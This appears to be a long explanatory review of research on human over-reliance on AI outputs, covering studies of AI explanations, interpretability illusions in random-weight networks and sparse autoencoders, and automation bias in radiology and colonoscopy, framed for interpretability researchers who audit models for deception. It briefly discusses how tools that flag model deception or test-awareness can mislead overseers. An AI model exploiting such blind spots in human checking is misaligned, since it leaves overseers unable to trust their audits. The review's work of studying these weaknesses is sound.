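People may also pay less attention to explanations that support what they already think. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's, and then made a final choice. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the AI, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, but participants received no feedback.

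When the AI agreed with them, people spent only about half as long on their final choice. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation telling participants to choose the opposite answer, and 87% did not follow it. This was the easiest case, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Ignoring the explanation was sensible for someone who only wanted the right answer, but a flawed explanation of a correct answer would also have gone unnoticed. This matters for interpretability researchers because they need the explanation itself to be right.

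When the AI disagreed, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Prior experience with AI changed both figures:

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, all formats | 51% | 40% |
| AI experience, all formats | 47% | 32% |
| No AI experience, text | 77% | 73% |
| AI experience, text | 51% | 37% |
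| AI experience, bar chart | 53% | 59% |

Experienced people were harder to persuade in general, so they rejected more bad advice but also slightly more good advice. They were only a little more selective, with a gap of 15 percentage points between their good and bad switches, compared with 11 for people without experience.

Text persuaded inexperienced people almost regardless of whether the AI was right. Experienced people resisted misleading text much better, but bar charts conveying the same kind of information misled them more often than text did. Perhaps they had learned to distrust fluent prose but still regarded charts as data. This explanation is speculative, because the analysis was exploratory, the groups were small and participants reported their own experience. If it is true, a researcher's scepticism about one interpretability tool may not carry over to the next.

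### Sensible output from untrained networks

In all of these experiments, people could have found the errors by looking more closely. The problem is harder when a tool produces sensible output even though the network has learned nothing for the output to describe.

In a classic warning from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons, and with enough comparisons, some will look meaningful by chance.

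*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted this better than chance.

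A correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network can give different words different activations, and a probe can use these to learn that certain words tend to appear in bad reviews. The prediction works, but it isn't evidence of what the network learned in training.

The researchers therefore compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On a task about parts of speech, the middle layers did better than the random copies. In another language model, the final layers held more information about the location of places than copies with mostly random weights. A comparison with random networks can support a claim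 as well as undermine it. Doing better than guessing shows that the information is present, while doing better than a random network also shows that training contributed to it.

The labels on SAE features have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of various sizes, some with random weights, and used an automated score to measure how well a short description of a feature explains when it is active. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. If a feature responds to a single word, a description of that word will be accurate whether or not the network has learned anything, so a researcher would be wrong to treat such a label as a discovery about the model's reasoning.

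In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the tool instead of the model. They trained SAEs on real language models but fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well when the researchers used them to edit the model's behaviour. "Random" is slightly too strong for some of them, because in one version each feature's direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves room for learning.

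In a separate test, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which could easily be mistaken for success. The SAEs had mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones. A researcher browsing such an SAE would see many sensible features and no sign that others were missing.

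These results are evidence about w, the share of wrong readings that look sensible. When a trained and an untrained network produce equally sensible labels, a sensible label is no evidence that the network learned the concept, so the researcher needs a different test.

### Illusions that survive a test

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps still look plausible after someone has randomised the weights of the network they are supposed to explain. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", even if it mostly reflects the edges in the photograph.

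In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, where single neurons seemed to represent a concept but did not. Researchers can easily be misled this way if they look only at the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, because the neuron may behave differently on other text.

Intervening on the network does not reliably prevent these illusions, because interventions can create illusions of their own, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes as expected, the researcher may conclude that the model normally uses that part for the task. But the replacement can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use for the task, in which case the explanation is wrong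 even though the prediction was correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an example of how correct experiments can support sensible but conflicting explanations. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still correct, and concludes that A produces it. Another switches off A, sees the same result, and concludes that B produces it.

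To find out that both are wrong, someone has to set A to 1 when the input is 0. If B alone determined the output, the output would stay at 0, but it changes to 1. Setting B to 1 also changes the output to 1, so both components matter. The experiment to run is obvious in this tiny network, but in a large one, a researcher who already has a satisfying explanation may not think to look for it.

Since then, researchers have found similar problems with newer methods, including some that search for whole circuits, and have proposed remedies for many of them. Some remedies limit the complexity of probes, and others test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Progress has been uneven, and seven years after the saliency experiments, Heap and colleagues still had to recommend comparisons with random networks as a routine step.

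### When explanations make checking cheaper

Explanations can still reduce over-reliance if they make it easier to check whether an answer is right. A rough calculation shows why the effort of checking matters, even to someone who is overconfident.

Suppose that relying on a wrong reading would waste ten hours of work, and that a one-hour check would reveal the error. The check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 10%, so a researcher who is 95% sure of a sensible reading will skip it. If such readings are right only 60% of the time, skipping the check wastes four hours on average. If a better tool cuts the check to 20 minutes, it becomes worthwhile at an error chance of just over 3%, and even a researcher who is 95% sure should run it.

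Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the task and the incentives can change the results. They cite some evidence from a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the researchers varied the pay and the difficulty of the explanations, people over-relied on the AI less in some conditions. A maze route is easy to check, because a person can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall.

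The results on the exam problems suggest the same thing. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given enough time judged the answer correctly 47% of the time when they saw it alone, and 64% of the time when they also saw arguments for and against it. Those who said they knew the answer were right 80% of the time without any explanation. Explanations also helped participants who could not solve the problem, but seeing both sides raised their accuracy by a smaller amount, ten percentage points. These results are consistent with explanations helping people check answers they could not easily work out themselves. However, the groups were small, and Palod and colleagues did not measure how much checking anyone did.

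A check helps only if it relies on something other than the output being checked. The data scientist who compared SHAP with a test on the same false ages made an easy check, but it wasn't independent. The result must also be clear enough for the person to recognise a failure. A route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong, but a person could still invent an explanation for a strange spike at age 38.

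Interpretability tools differ in how easily their outputs can be checked. A researcher can test an attribution graph independently by suppressing features in the original model, though this can't always rule out a second pathway. There is no obvious experiment for testing an NLA's statement that a model "suspects a test". A researcher can quickly look for the same theme in the NLA's output at neighbouring words, but that output comes from the same tool and may contain the same errors.

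Comparisons with random networks can also take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 randomised versions are enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and some kinds of randomisation need no retraining and only one extra model run per version. The remaining difficulty is deciding when to make the comparison. Researchers who compare only when an output looks strange will miss the errors that look sensible.

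## How a run of correct outputs reduces checking

Researchers can catch plausible-looking errors by checking outputs at random. But if a tool is usually right, most of these checks find no errors. People tend to check less when their effort is rarely rewarded, so they miss more of the errors that remain.

Psychologists use the overlapping terms "automation bias" and "complacency". Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that a person monitors an automated system less than they should and that failures result. Checking less is therefore not complacent in itself, since a good tool may need fewer checks.

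### What a researcher sees while checking less

Suppose a tool produces 200 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, and a check always reveals an error. A researcher who picks outputs to check at random can expect these results:

| Share checked | Checks | Errors found | Errors missed | Error rate if unchecked outputs count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 10% | 20 | 1 | 9 | 0.5% |

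Either way, it takes 20 checks to find one error. If each check takes one hour and each missed error adds ten hours of work, as assumed earlier, the researcher saves time by not checking at all. If the output goes into the safety audit of a new model, a missed error could add far more than 20 hours of work, so the checks are worth doing.

The last column shows how a decline in checking can sustain itself. A researcher who counts unchecked outputs as successes, as in the earlier model of trust updating, will think the tool has become five times more reliable, when only the amount of checking has changed. There is also about a one-in-three chance that 20 random checks will find no errors, which would make the tool's record look perfect.

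Research on automation broadly fits this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when the system didn't explain its behaviour. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours underestimate the possibility of an error. It also notes that people's attention slips when they watch for rare, unpredictable events for hours, so some missed failures have little to do with trust.

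Interpretability tools are nowhere near that reliable, but errors that look sensible can make them seem more reliable than they are.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The suggestions were correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

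Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group, shown here with the radiologists' accuracy:

| Group | Readers | Experience with mammography | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
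| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would see almost no benefit from ten years of practice. Experience helped when the AI was wrong, but even the most experienced group then misjudged more than half of the mammograms.

The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. The AI was correct on 38 of the 50 mammograms, so they probably overrated it. But given how low they rated their own skill, following the AI was a fairly reasonable choice.

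Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, so accuracy could have fallen partly because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder. Part of the fall must come from the suggestions, because inexperienced readers followed the AI more often than the others when it suggested too high a category, and difficult images alone would not explain that pattern very well. A more important limitation here is that every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether that run made them less careful. They might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often without it.

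### Why experienced aneurysm readers did not shift

In a later study, the most experienced radiologists did much better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

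The researchers compared how the radiologists rated these harmless structures with and without the AI's mark. Each group had three readers, who made 30 such ratings between them:

| Group | "Certainly no aneurysm" without AI | "Certainly no aneurysm" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

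The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms, up from 9. But the AI helped them find all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it.

The experts in this study had spent 4 to 14 years in neuroradiology, and those in the mammography study averaged about 11 years of practice, so experience probably does not explain why the experts in this study held firm. The kind of error is a more plausible explanation. A false mark directs the reader to one spot on the scan, where an expert can recognise a harmless loop in a vessel. A wrong BI-RADS category is a judgment about how suspicious an image looks, so the radiologist has no single feature to check.

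The radiologists also had less reason to become complacent. They saw only five correct examples beforehand, and then the AI raised a false alarm on half of the scans. Kim and colleagues told them to look for aneurysms, and suspect that they searched more thoroughly than they would in a busy clinic. With only three experts, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. They would then be relying on the AI without trusting it. An interpretability researcher could be in a similar position if a tool flagged deception in a model shortly before its release.

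### When the tool misses something

Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms. If the AI overlooks an aneurysm, there is no mark to inspect, and the reader has to search the whole scan. Many of their radiologists assumed the manufacturer had designed the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it might overlook. Readers at every level of experience also worked faster with the AI, and the most experienced took 118 seconds per scan instead of 154.

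AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes an eye-tracking study of cancers that AI missed. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These changes in looking are more direct evidence of reduced checking than a wrong final answer, because a reader can search an image carefully and still defer to the AI.

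People can search less without becoming less accurate overall. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists assessed 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The average time for the two readings of each mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%, but the share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and found 16 they had missed.

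The radiologists made fewer mistakes in total, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary recall. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists moved towards it. Something similar could happen if a researcher used a tool that seldom flags deception to examine a model in which deception is common. The researcher would wrongly identify deception less often, but might also stop looking for cases the tool does not flag.

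### What longer exposure does to unaided skill

A few hours with an AI system can't show what happens over months of use. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system was then on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the "off" days in the three months after.

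| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, people's eyes moved less across the image when an AI was marking polyps.

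However, the study was observational, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani suggests that heavier workloads and tiredness could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

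Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still expects some confounding and notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier figures had been unusually high by chance.

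Even in colonoscopies with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced. This could be because the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or because fewer of the later patients had adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI system, while they used it, and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

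| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance after the removal differed significantly from its starting level. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible.

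Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using the AI. A temporary change in how carefully people search would explain this recovery better than a loss of skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, separate automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. If a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. This is harmless until the tool fails or is unavailable. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. For an interpretability researcher,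 the practice might consist of working out what a model is doing from its transcripts and from experiments, without the tool's labels or texts. A researcher who stops doing this may become worse at the very checks that could expose the tool's errors.

### Warnings, training and judging first

One possible remedy is to show people the tool's failures before they start to rely on it. This should interrupt the run of correct outputs and teach them what an error looks like. None of the medical studies above compared people who had practised on failures with people who had not, so they don't measure the effect of this training.

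Telling people about failures is easier. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), which reports two experiments with a total of 92 radiologists. In one experiment, before assessing 15 pairs of mammograms, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, while others watched one about its benefits, one about both, or none. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, whichever video they had seen. In the other experiment, heat maps and numerical explanations also had little effect.

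In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports a similar result from a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. General warnings may fail because they don't help people recognise the particular cases in which the AI is wrong. But more specific introductions, such as the sample predictions Ventura and colleagues showed their lay participants, also did little to improve calibration.

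Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to look for evidence themselves, and will notice if the AI disagrees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents first assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, they saw the images again with their own first answers and the AI's output.

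The residents changed their category in 9.7% of the readings. The share of suspicious cases they recognised, as judged by two experts, rose from 72% to 82%. The 9.7% looks small compared with the influence in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the AI may have agreed with most of the residents' first answers. The study also had no group that saw the AI's output straight away, and no group that took a second look without it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of judging first.

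Judging first doesn't remove the problem, since participants in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues also answered first and still often switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. It also takes more time. Radiologists in the aneurysm study needed 179 seconds per scan without AI and 136 seconds with it, so an unaided reading would take them longer than the whole assisted one, even before they saw the AI's marks.

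Interpretability researchers could write down what they expect before opening an attribution graph. This would work best for questions they can partly answer in other ways, for example by changing the prompt and watching the output. Researchers often read an NLA's text because they have no idea what an activation represents, so a guess made beforehand would give them little to compare the text with.

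Dratsch suggested other safeguards in the Radiological Society of North America's news report *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They include showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these.

### Experience in the subject and experience with the tool

The "very experienced" people in these studies had years of practice in medicine, but little or none with the AI in question:

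| Study | Experience in the subject | Use of the AI during the study | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 5 to 130 months (group averages) | 50 mammograms | Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions |
| Kim and colleagues | 6 months to 14 years | 5 examples and 20 scans | Ratings of false alarms |
| Budzyń and colleagues | More than 2,000 colonoscopies | Up to about three months | Detection without AI |
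| Pedersen and colleagues | At least 100 colonoscopies | 69 to 312 colonoscopies | Detection before, during and after use |

The two radiology studies suggest that knowing the subject offers some protection against a tool's errors. The colonoscopy studies cover longer use, but they measured how well doctors detect growths, not whether the doctors came to trust the AI more or check it less. None of the four studies tracked how often people accepted wrong advice over months of using the same tool. In interpretability, Kaur and colleagues' experiment came closer by recording hours of tool use, but it compared different people at one point in time.

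Subject knowledge may also protect interpretability researchers less than it protects radiologists. A neuroradiologist can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the blood vessel, but even an experienced researcher can't tell by looking at a list of activations that an NLA has described it wrongly. Senior researchers may therefore resemble the inexperienced readers, who had little knowledge to check the AI's suggestion against. The comparison fits attribution graphs less well, because researchers can test them by intervening on the model.

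Long use of a tool also doesn't guarantee that a researcher has seen many of its failures. Suppose two researchers each use a tool 1,000 times and 5% of its outputs are wrong. The one who checks half of the outputs will find about 25 errors, and the one who checks a tenth will find about five. A survey that recorded only how long they had used the tool would put them in the same group.

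## How practice trains the eye: evidence from radiology

The number of hours a researcher has used a tool is a poor guide to how many of its failures they have seen, but those hours might still teach them to see more in its output. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, meaning that practice lets people extract information from an image that they could not before. Radiology offers some of the best evidence on this, because radiologists read thousands of images and a later test often shows whether they were right.

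Perceptual learning is different from learning facts. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes medical students who could not interpret a new chest X-ray after a month with textbooks on the subject. In a test that all Dutch radiology residents take twice a year, scores on images at first rise faster than scores on factual questions. Image scores improve by about 17 percentage points in the first year, and the gain halves each year until it is about 2 points at the end of training. The estimated ceiling is only 56% of the possible points, so learning slows while residents still make many mistakes.

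### How skilled readers look at an image

Experts look at an abnormality sooner than novices do, and they look at fewer other places first. A novice looking for a nodule in the lungs may spend time on the heart, which is conspicuous but irrelevant. Teachers often tell students to inspect the anatomy in a fixed order, but experts don't do this. In one experiment, students who had learned the method looked at more of the image but didn't read it more accurately.

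Experts also know more about how much normal tissue varies. In eye-tracking studies of mammograms, residents and specialists looked at similar places, but specialists compared a suspicious spot with the rest of the breast, while residents relied more on how conspicuous it was. In the researchers' measurements, the spots that specialists wrongly called cancer resembled the ones they correctly called cancer. A specialist who looked again at a false alarm would presumably find little in the image to suggest a mistake.

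Expert radiologists form an overall impression of a mammogram so quickly that they can tell abnormal from normal better than chance after half a second. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), people without training did no better than chance, even with unlimited time. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on older mammograms that had looked normal at the time. The radiologists could, to some extent, pick out the women who later developed cancer.

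Radiologists appear to gain a real skill from practice, but one specific to the kind of images they read. Experienced radiologists do worse when a mammogram is upside down, and the difference grows with years of experience, whereas residents do equally well either way. Waite and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo, the hidden character in a series of children's books.

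However, a radiologist's first impression of an image is not very reliable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. Only 13 were consistent enough between the two occasions to meet the usual minimum standard, and agreement between radiologists was poor. It is also unclear how much the first impression helps in normal reading. In one experiment, people searched chest X-rays through a small window that moved with their gaze, and experts found no more nodules when they had first glimpsed the whole image.

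Scanning an X-ray the way an expert does isn't enough to diagnose it accurately. Waite and colleagues describe a study that included radiographers, who take X-rays and check their technical quality but don't make diagnoses. The radiographers' eye movements did not differ significantly from those of senior radiologists. Residents' eye movements did differ from the senior radiologists', yet the residents made more accurate diagnoses than the radiographers.

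### Seeing better and saying yes more often

A radiologist who starts finding more cancers may have become better at seeing them, or may simply call more images suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal. (Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", and 100% minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".) Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

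d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, the reader's ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones in yes-or-no decisions. A d′ of 0 means the reader does no better than chance. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the reader wants before saying yes. It is negative for readers who say yes readily and positive for those who are reluctant.

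Suppose a reader's results change like this over a year:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| One year later | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |

The reader now finds half of the abnormalities they used to miss, but d′, which measures how well they tell abnormal images from normal ones, has hardly changed. They have become more willing to call an image abnormal. If 10 of 1,000 images are abnormal, the reader finds nine instead of eight, and false alarms rise from 198 to about 337.

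This change may be worthwhile if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But the reader could easily mistake it for growing skill, especially if they hear about their hits more often than their false alarms. An interpretability researcher who reports more signs of deception after six months with a tool may be in the same position.

### Volume and years of reading in mammography

Some research supports the idea that the radiologists who read the most mammograms read them best, but practice alone may not be enough. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005) reported that, in a study its own team led, more experienced doctors were 50% less likely to call a mammogram abnormal by mistake. But individual doctors' hit rates ranged from 29% to 97%.

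Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, asked 28 Spanish radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the other women were free of cancer two years later. Molins and colleagues published hit rates and specificity, from which d′ and c follow approximately:

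| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not routine readers (7) | 84% | 44% | 1.15 | −0.42 |
| Routine readers (21) | 85% | 34% | 1.45 | −0.31 |
| Routine, under 5,000 a year | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Routine, over 5,000 a year | 85% | 33% | 1.48 | −0.30 |
| Routine, under 45 years old | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
| Routine, over 45 years old | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |

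In a study by Molins and colleagues, radiologists who routinely read mammograms read them better than those who did not. Among the routine readers, neither reading volume nor years of practice made a significant difference. Older radiologists raised fewer false alarms than younger ones but also found fewer cancers, so the two groups differed mainly in how readily they called a mammogram suspicious. False-alarm rates were much higher than in real screening, partly because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases.

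Other results are similarly mixed. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (2009), a Dutch study of 106,093 screening examinations, found almost no correlation between radiologists' experience and their cancer detection rate (0.06). Detection rate correlated much more strongly with how often they referred women for further tests (0.75). The statistics imply that the study included only about eight radiologists, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), a small pilot study, found that radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week correctly cleared 75% of the normal cases, compared with 59% for those who read 101 to 200.

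Waite and colleagues conclude that experience is necessary for expertise but does not guarantee it. In one study they cite, a first-year resident found more nodules on chest scans than a specialist in chest radiology.

Even a clear link between volume and accuracy would be hard to interpret. Molins and colleagues point out that high-volume radiologists may be more accurate because they have better equipment or feedback, rather than because they read more images. They call for evidence that individual radiologists improve as they read more. In their own data, routine readers who followed up the women they had referred raised fewer false alarms, which hints that feedback matters. But 18 of the 21 routine readers did so, leaving only three for comparison, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

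Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, examined feedback on a much larger scale, with 96 American radiologists and 651,671 screening mammograms. When a screening mammogram looks suspicious, the woman returns for more detailed images. Sometimes the same radiologist reads these, and so gets direct feedback on the first decision. Buist and colleagues compared radiologists by how often this happened:

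| Own recalled cases followed up per year | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.39 | 0.07 |

Buist and colleagues take their results as evidence that such feedback improves screening. The radiologists with more feedback did find more cancers, but d′, calculated here from the unadjusted averages, is nearly the same in both groups, so the difference looks like a change of criterion. Its cause is also uncertain, because radiologists who recall more women have more recalled cases to follow up. Those with more follow-up also read more mammograms and were more likely to have specialist training.

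This kind of feedback is also incomplete, because a radiologist who follows up only on the women they recalled learns which recalls were false alarms but not which of the women they cleared had cancer.

### Training with known answers

Experiments can get round some of these problems by assigning people to feedback at random. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, recruited 125 medical interns in the Netherlands, of whom 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. One group got no feedback and another learned whether each answer was right. The third group saw the right diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All of them then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback:

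| Feedback during training | Correct in the test | Mean confidence | Fit between confidence and accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 | 0.05 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 | 0.12 |
| Right answer explained | 68% | 6.4 | 0.19 |

Practice on twenty X-rays with feedback considerably improved accuracy, and adding an explanation helped little more than just showing which answers were wrong. Confidence also became a better guide to accuracy, although even in the best group it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

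R² measures how closely confidence and accuracy rise and fall together. It doesn't measure calibration in the sense used so far, because it could be perfect even if everyone were 30 points too confident. If a confidence of 5.7 counts as 57%, the group without feedback was overconfident by about 8 percentage points, while the group with simple feedback was underconfident by about 1 point and the group with explanations by about 4.

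But the gap between confidence and accuracy closed mainly because accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, while confidence rose by only about six. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the interns may have become better at reading X-rays rather than at judging their own readings. Feedback also did not improve the fit on difficult cases, where R² stayed at 0.01 or 0.02, though the test contained only two of them. Difficult cases probably matter most for interpretability researchers.

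A much longer course of training shows how quickly some people can learn. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) taught 142 people with no knowledge of X-rays, mostly undergraduates, to recognise hip fractures. Participants judged one image after another without being taught any rules, and after each mistake they saw the image again with arrows marking any fracture. Surgery had confirmed every fracture.

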